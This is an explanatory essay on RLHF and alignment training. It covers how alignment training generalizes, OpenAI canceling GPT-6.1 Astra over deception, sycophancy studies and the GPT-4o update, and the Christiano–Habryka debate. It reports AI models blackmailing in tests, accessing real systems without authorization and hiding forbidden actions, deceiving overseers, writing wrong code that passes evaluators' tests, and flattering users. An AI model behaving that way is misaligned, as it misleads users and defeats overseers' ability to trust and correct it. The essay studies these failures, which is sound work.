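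Training on examples close to the test could also hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic used such examples for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

These results offer only limited support for ordinary RLHF, because most of the experiments used SFT on answers that Claude wrote and revised according to written principles, with no human comparisons. The results also come from tests with fictional scenarios on Anthropic's own smaller and older models. However, Kutasov and colleagues reported similar effects when they used the prompts in reinforcement learning, and found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. So the gap came from what the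 RLHF data covered, and better data could narrow it.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports broader carry-over from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer. They compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computation on only the usual data.

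The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all of them. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model was significantly worse on 3. In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including one on cheating at programming tasks. This is strong evidence that a small amount of training can affect behavior well outside its subject. But the rewards came from written criteria instead of raters' choices between answers, and some of the evaluations were OpenAI's own.

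Results vary so much partly because good behavior in training is compatible with many different values. A model that declines to help with fraud might have learned to care about victims, to obey the law or just to avoid the word "fraud". *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if each is first trained on documents about a different set of principles.

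Anthropic's later assessment was less hopeful than the May experiments might suggest. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

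In July, Anthropic had reported some of these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and one at the UK AI Security Institute partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

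Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every new model since Opus 4.5, so at least some of the models involved had presumably benefited from them. The evidence as a whole supports a weaker version of the third premise. Alignment training often fails to carry over, especially when it consists of ordinary chats, but developers can sometimes make it carry over.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

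OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, a polished and capable model, suggests that alignment is more than polish. The company canceled it in September 2026, a few weeks before the planned launch. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

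The decision had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks that a model handles without human help. The model's reported failures concern whether people can trust a system that acts on its own, which is much closer to the wide sense of alignment. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it was rude or offensive.

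OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch doesn't prove that it put safety ahead of business, because deception is also a product defect. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or opens applications without permission, and a public disaster would hurt the brand far more than a canceled launch. But the decision counts against the view that the company's safety work was purely cosmetic, because OpenAI tested for behavior that an ordinary user might not notice and acted on what it found.

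OpenAI also applies such tests to models that the public can't use. Jain said that development had to be safe whether a model was inside the company or being prepared for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment testing and close monitoring as safeguards for internal use. A model used only by OpenAI's staff doesn't need to appeal to customers and is unlikely to offend the public, so brand safety can explain only part of that precaution.

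## What happens when user approval is the training target

Customers would object to a chatbot that lied about its work, but many like one better when it agrees with them too easily. A company that trains a model on users' approval can therefore make it more popular while making its advice worse.

### Approval, reflection and welfare

Suppose a user plans to quit her job and spend her $40,000 savings on a food truck, and she asks a chatbot for its opinion. Her plan assumes 200 customers a day from the first week. The chatbot could call the plan bold and suggest a name for the truck. Or it could point out that everything depends on the 200 customers, and suggest renting a truck for a few weekends first.

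She would probably click thumbs-up on the praise, so it has her immediate approval. After an evening spent looking up how many customers food trucks get, she would probably endorse the criticism on reflection. Both judgments can differ from what is good for her. She might lose the money and still be glad that someone encouraged her, or keep it and still resent the criticism.

Preference data records immediate approval. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess her plan to put her savings into a food truck. A rater comparing possible answers spends a few minutes on them and has no savings at stake. The user has more at stake when she clicks a feedback button, but she also wants the plan to be good. Both judge the answer before they know how the food truck will do.

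Agreement is not always sycophancy. If the plan were sound, praise would be accurate.

### How over-optimization works

Even if raters always chose the better answer, a reward model would only approximate their choices, and training against it can exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimized answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

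One way they optimized was best-of-n sampling, the selection step in Meta's rejection sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the probabilities of the selected answers have moved from those of the starting model, whose average quality counts as zero. The constant $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the curve looks like this:

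| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 (the peak) |
| More than $10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

These values of $a$ and $b$ make the arithmetic easy, but they put the peak at an impractically large number of answers. In the experiments, which went up to 60,000 answers, true quality began to fall much sooner for at least some of the reward models. The smaller reward model's own score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think quality was still improving well past the peak.

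PPO produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. It moved much farther from the starting model for the same improvement, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the two methods. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve true quality at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

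DPO drops the reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

The gold model had learned from raters' choices, so even "true quality" in these experiments means rater approval. More comparisons would help a reward model predict what raters like, but if raters like the praise for the food truck, a model that predicted their preferences perfectly would still give it a high score.

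### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic's Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters in the company's own data preferred answers that matched the user's views. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected a rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

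The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the user a higher score than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

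More recent work suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weak overall and depends on who they are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, checked whether the preferred answer in each pair agreed with the user more than the other answer did:

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap, all claims | Gap, false claims about morals or relationships |
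|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Some of the overall gap is harmless because it comes from cases where the user was right. The Chatbot Arena result in the last column is more worrying, because visitors strongly favored agreement on moral and personal questions even when the user was wrong.

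A weak preference can have a large effect, as with raters' split over short and detailed answers. If 55% of raters prefer the praise for the food truck, a reward model scores it about 0.2 points higher than the criticism. If the model was equally likely to praise or criticize the plan before RLHF, the version that best satisfies the training objective with InstructGPT's KL penalty would praise it more than 99.9% of the time, though real training may not get close to that.

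In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user states a false belief. On 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the false belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, so optimizing for preferences can reduce sycophancy when the reward favors correction.

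Length is also easy to reward by mistake. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on optimizing answer length. It argued that this cast doubt on both the reported gains from PPO and the tests used to measure them. The 2024 work on DPO found that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and might even make it worse.

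Raters can also reward answers whose errors they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments with known correct answers before and after ordinary RLHF, using a reward that wasn't designed to encourage deception. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators came up with. Its code became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. For the food truck, the equivalent would be a detailed financial forecast with an error that neither the user nor the rater could find.

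### How sycophantic chatbots affect users

The strongest evidence of harm comes from personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong.

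They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. There was no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproval.

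*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation and felt more understood. They did not become more open to being wrong or feel better understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

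Flattering advice can nevertheless be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

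Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users learn something from the advice and discount the flattery. The result doesn't contradict the experiments on personal conflicts, because those compared different kinds of chatbot, not chatbot advice with no advice. The food truck's owner might learn about permits and running costs from a flattering answer and still be worse off than with an honest one.

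### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a case in which a commercial chatbot became too eager to please. It explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

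Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores honest criticism 1 point above flattery, while the click signal scores flattery 3 points above criticism. If clicks have 20% of the weight, criticism scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 30%, flattery scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points.

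Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch because users had responded well. Their response was a poor check because OpenAI measured it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training.

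OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first post on the episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it promised further changes:

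- It would treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if users liked the model.
- It would test for sycophancy before each release and give expert testers' impressions more weight.
- It might let volunteers try some updates early.
- It would announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations.

OpenAI's later decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over deception is consistent with the first promise.

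The episode is weaker evidence that the click reward was the cause than people often assume, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the click reward from the other changes. There is still good reason to suspect it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback favors agreement most when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because they may share the question's mistake. Users who click are always judging answers to their own questions, while paid raters often judge answers to someone else's.

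### Leaderboard votes

A developer can also optimize for approval without using it as a reward. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and a high rank is good publicity. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some developers could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Selecting a version this way is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers.

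In the study's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, roughly the lead an early GPT-4 had over Tülu 2. Some of the gain would be luck, because the highest of 20 noisy scores tends to overstate a model's quality. The simulated gain doesn't measure any company's actual advantage.

The study found that only a handful of developers knew about private testing. The practice can be defended as ordinary product development, and it would be fair if every developer had the same chance to use it. Equal access would make the ranking fairer, but visitors would still vote for whatever they like right after reading, including, judging by the Meta study, agreement with false moral claims.

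### Whether preference tuning is the cause

Recent models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, and the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none from the GPT-6 series. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time.

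Preference tuning is best described as one of several causes of sycophancy. All 14 models had presumably gone through some form of it, yet some hardly ever agreed inappropriately, so it doesn't make sycophancy inevitable. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training probably contributed too.

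Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. The Meta team trained a small Llama model using an AI judge and rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on their opposites. The team had chosen the values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports a related problem with training for a friendly manner.

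Some of the pressure toward sycophancy arises after training. When the Meta team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, all 14 models became more sycophantic, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### What can reduce it

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that is just large enough to keep RLHF from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the food truck example, subtracting 0.2 points from the reward for praise would make the two answers equally likely again. But applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers have not yet tested their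 penalty in training.

Developers can also change the data. The Meta team recommends checking how often the preferred answers agree with false claims and rebalancing the dataset before training. For personalization, it suggests leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for correction.

A system prompt is cheaper than either, but making a model more honest can lower user approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% without the instruction and 8.7% when it was told to agree. They then had about 400 people discuss policy with the model or get its feedback on emails. Participants found the model less respectful and less satisfying with the accuracy instruction than without it.

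Companies gain little by making models more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as users want.

OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would help if users came to regret flattery. The food truck's owner might regret it after seeing how many customers she got. But participants in the three-week study kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it, while being less satisfied with the people around them. Their opinions of the chatbot at the end of the study would have given a company no reason to change it.

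## Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF, and what its success did for AI safety

ChatGPT's users liked it from the first week, and some people who worry about advanced AI concluded that safety researchers had made a costly mistake. Their complaint joins two arguments. The first is that RLHF turned an existing language model into a viable product. The second is that the safety researchers who developed RLHF therefore sped up AI development and did more harm than good. Together, the arguments need five premises:

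1. RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models.
2. ChatGPT would not have succeeded without it.
3. ChatGPT's success drew money and companies into AI, which brought dangerous systems closer.
4. Nobody else would have developed RLHF in time.
5. The lost time cost more than the research was worth to safety.

All five have to be true. For example, if another company would have developed RLHF just as soon, the safety researchers changed little, no matter how important the method was.

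### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left the company in early 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, he defended that work in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

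Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that this made no sense to him so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was about the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. He argued that good supervised data would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details, such as keeping the model from saying controversial things. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

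Christiano answered that RLHF had made only a modest difference. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy for anyone to try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training "on good dialogs" would have had a very similar effect. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Ajeya Cotra, another AI risk researcher, also attributed most of the excitement to a free and convenient chat window.

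Taken literally, Habryka's claim is wrong. ChatGPT started from GPT-3.5, a newer base model than GPT-3, and went through SFT as well as RLHF. RLHF could still have mattered most, but testing that requires comparing two models with the same base.

### Two models with the same base

The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with PPO. Scale AI found the newer model better at some tasks and slightly worse at others. Users' impressions also varied. One commenter on Christiano's post, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, saw a large improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one after that. Another had been unimpressed when trying to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and noticed a clear improvement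 the day ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI warned that it used the best data available at the time for each model, so the two may differ in more than the training method. More importantly, raters influenced both models, since text-davinci-002 had learned partly from model answers that they scored highly. The small gap therefore supports Christiano's view that a company could do without PPO, but it doesn't show how good a model would have been if nobody had rated its answers.

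### What ChatGPT's makers changed

In March 2023, four of the people who built ChatGPT told MIT Technology Review that they had not expected it to be a hit and did not fully understand its success (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said "We don't know" about its viral spread.

Liam Fedus said the team had used the same language model as InstructGPT and a similar training method, adding some conversational data and adjusting the process. (He presumably meant a later InstructGPT model, since the ones in the 2022 paper started from GPT-3.) The conversational data had "a big positive impact". John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. Leike noted that the same basic models had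 been available to developers for almost a year.

This account fits Christiano's explanation well. The journalist Heaven calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but the team put more stress on dialogue and access. However, InstructGPT had already gone through RLHF, so comparing it with ChatGPT can show only what OpenAI added afterwards. RLHF could still have been essential to ChatGPT.

The team also said that raters ranked answers highly when the model explained that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, so it learned to do this often, although nobody had explicitly written the line into its training. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that training on human preferences had also taught it to refuse many requests. Before the launch, OpenAI's limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than other models, which helped persuade the team to release it. RLHF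 may therefore have mattered more to OpenAI's willingness to launch than to users' enthusiasm. Even that is uncertain, because the team already considered GPT-3.5 safe enough.

OpenAI's staff did not act as if they had removed the last obstacle to a mass-market product. According to an account quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Their surprise fits the idea that the public had badly underestimated the existing technology.

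### Exams and a chatbot trained on 1,000 examples

GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was nearly the same before and after RLHF, which suggests that its knowledge came from pretraining. But the test hid much of what tuning is for, because OpenAI put worked exam questions, with explanations and answers, before each new question. A base model can continue that pattern without knowing how to respond to an ordinary request, such as a single line that a customer types into a chat window with no examples.

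A better base model can also improve the conversation itself. On 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service, raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time, though both models had gone through RLHF. InstructGPT had a similar win rate, 73%, over its SFT-only version. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts and raters were different and GPT-4's tuning had also improved, but it makes it hard to treat the base model as a minor factor.

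Meta researchers made the boldest case for doing without RLHF. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 such examples, with no preference data. Three-quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers.

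Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. These are the shares of comparisons that LIMA won or tied:

| Compared with | LIMA won or tied |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The first row is impressive because OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-003. But LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, and counting ties as successes makes LIMA look better. LIMA could hold a conversation without training on any dialogues, and adding 30 handwritten ones to its training data made it much better at this. That is close to what Christiano had predicted for supervised training on good dialogues.

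Later work weakened the idea that tuning teaches only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a Llama 3 model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with ones trained on 1,000 examples of either grade-school math or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific examples worked far better for those tasks. Both kinds of training were supervised, though, so the result supports choosing the right data rather than using RLHF.

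The experiments with Zephyr and Tülu 3 are more direct evidence about RLHF, because they kept the base model fixed. DPO improved Zephyr's MT-Bench score when extra SFT did not, and preference tuning raised the largest Tülu 3 model's chat score far more than its average across all tests. So Christiano seems to have underestimated how much preference tuning makes answers more appealing, but to have been about right that it adds little to a large model's general ability. Neither project used PPO for preference tuning, which also supports his prediction that companies would find other ways to do the job.

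### Average quality and the rate of bad answers

These comparisons all concern typical answers, but a company releasing a chatbot under its own name also has to worry about the worst ones.

Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers on average, but one says something appalling in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the other in 1 in 100,000. At a million conversations a day, the first would produce about 1,000 potential scandals and the second about 10. A test with 300 prompts, like LIMA's, would have about a 74% chance of eliciting no appalling answers from the worse chatbot.

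One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a model largely on how well it avoids bad answers. The participant called this guess pretty uninformed. A larger effect on bad answers is plausible because PPO, unlike SFT on good examples, also trains the model on its own bad answers.

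LIMA's results are consistent with the guess. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Its training set had only 13 examples dealing with toxic or malicious requests, and more might have helped, so these results don't show that SFT can't do better.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 don't settle the question either. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and on one test it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF, and OpenAI credits the improvement to several measures, including more SFT data. OpenAI also says models can still be "brittle on unsafe inputs" after RLHF, partly because of incomplete instructions to raters.

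### Bing as a possible natural experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that behaved far worse than ChatGPT. It sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. After one user published its instructions, it told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Zvi's *AI #1* lists this exchange among the best-known examples of the chatbot's bad behavior.

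The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early GPT-4 without RLHF, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Less than three months had passed since ChatGPT's launch, too little time for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system, and the Bing chatbot repeated itself as untuned models do. If he was right, Bing was a test of RLHF. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, said Branwen's explanation matched some of his own suspicions but called it speculation.

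Habryka thought that, if the guess was right, the world had just seen the next best thing to RLHF, and it was "economically unviable". That would mean Christiano's supervised alternative had failed in public.

Other explanations fit the same behavior:

- **Poor fine-tuning.** One commenter accepted Branwen's account but thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's early LaMDA chatbot repeated itself like that, and neither had gone through RLHF.
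- **A larger model.** *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the LessWrong post by evhub that collected many of the examples, raised the "scary hypothesis" that such failures are harder to remove from more capable models.
- **Live search.** Bing could read what people had just written about it online, so reports of its strange behavior could end up in its own prompt and encourage more of it.

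Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. This supports part of Branwen's guess but does not establish what training the February version had received.

The finished GPT-4, released that month, was not known for such outbursts, which counts somewhat against the "scary hypothesis", at least for ordinary chat.

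"Economically unviable" was also too strong. Microsoft kept the chatbot running and limited the damage by capping conversations at a few turns. This crude fix made the product worse, but it is the kind of workaround Christiano meant when he wrote that other techniques could fix many obvious problems.

Bing shows that a strong base model and a chat window were not enough for a well-behaved product, but it doesn't show that RLHF was the only method that would have worked. No one released ChatGPT both with and without RLHF, so any conclusion is tentative. Most plausibly, RLHF was not what drew people to ChatGPT, but it helped keep the rate of embarrassing answers low.

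### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

The second argument is that the research did harm because RLHF was commercially valuable. Christiano's main reply is that the research had a purpose RLHF itself could not fulfill.

He believed the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected problems with this, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do something catastrophic. He wanted to study remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

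RLHF was meant to overcome that objection. Debate and similar proposals also learn a reward from human judgments, so they could reuse parts of RLHF. Christiano argued that researchers would learn more about the basic method's failures by building it than by reasoning about them in advance. He also argued that a field that avoided anything useful would lack practical experience when it needed it.

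He also responded to the criticism that RLHF makes models look well behaved and so hides their problems. He thought that without RLHF, companies would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model misleading the people who judge it, which is the failure he most wanted to study.

He thought even a successful delay might not have helped, because if AI systems had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and then invested more suddenly. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and become less popular.

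He conceded that it was reasonable to think releasing ChatGPT had been "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until RLHF arrived. He also thought it was a stronger complaint that people motivated by safety had helped train large language models at all than that they had worked on RLHF.

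### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. Christiano at first found this absurd, but the two were using different totals for AI investment. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, counting spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

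Another commenter thought the total was much too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people, a large part of its workforce. The commenter guessed it was closer to $50 billion for all of them combined, in which case an extra $10 billion would have been a much bigger change.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how long powerful AI would have been delayed if ChatGPT had not been released. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka closer to 8 to 16. Most of the gap comes from Habryka's assumption that the new money would go much more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, which he guessed made it 3 to 5 times as harmful per dollar. Multiplying the middle of Christiano's range, 2.5 weeks, by 4 gives 10 weeks, which is inside Habryka's range. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had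 set off a race between Google and Microsoft, two companies he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories.

These numbers measure the effect of releasing ChatGPT. The effect of RLHF research is smaller:

$$\text{weeks due to the research} = \text{weeks due to ChatGPT} \times \text{share due to RLHF} \times \text{chance that nobody else would have done it}$$

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Half of 12 weeks is 6, and an even chance that someone else would have done the same work in time reduces that to 3. Christiano's 2.5 weeks, with a 20% share for RLHF and the same even chance, gives under two days. The 20% and the even chance are invented for the example, but the calculation shows how two people can differ by a few weeks on ChatGPT and by a much larger proportion on how harmful the research was.

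In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". He thought that put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top 10. He didn't think this did much harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done in 2018 that losing a week of it mattered little.

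### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano thought that RLHF was bound to come even if the safety researchers had done something else. He pointed out that Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would have tried RLHF or something equally good.

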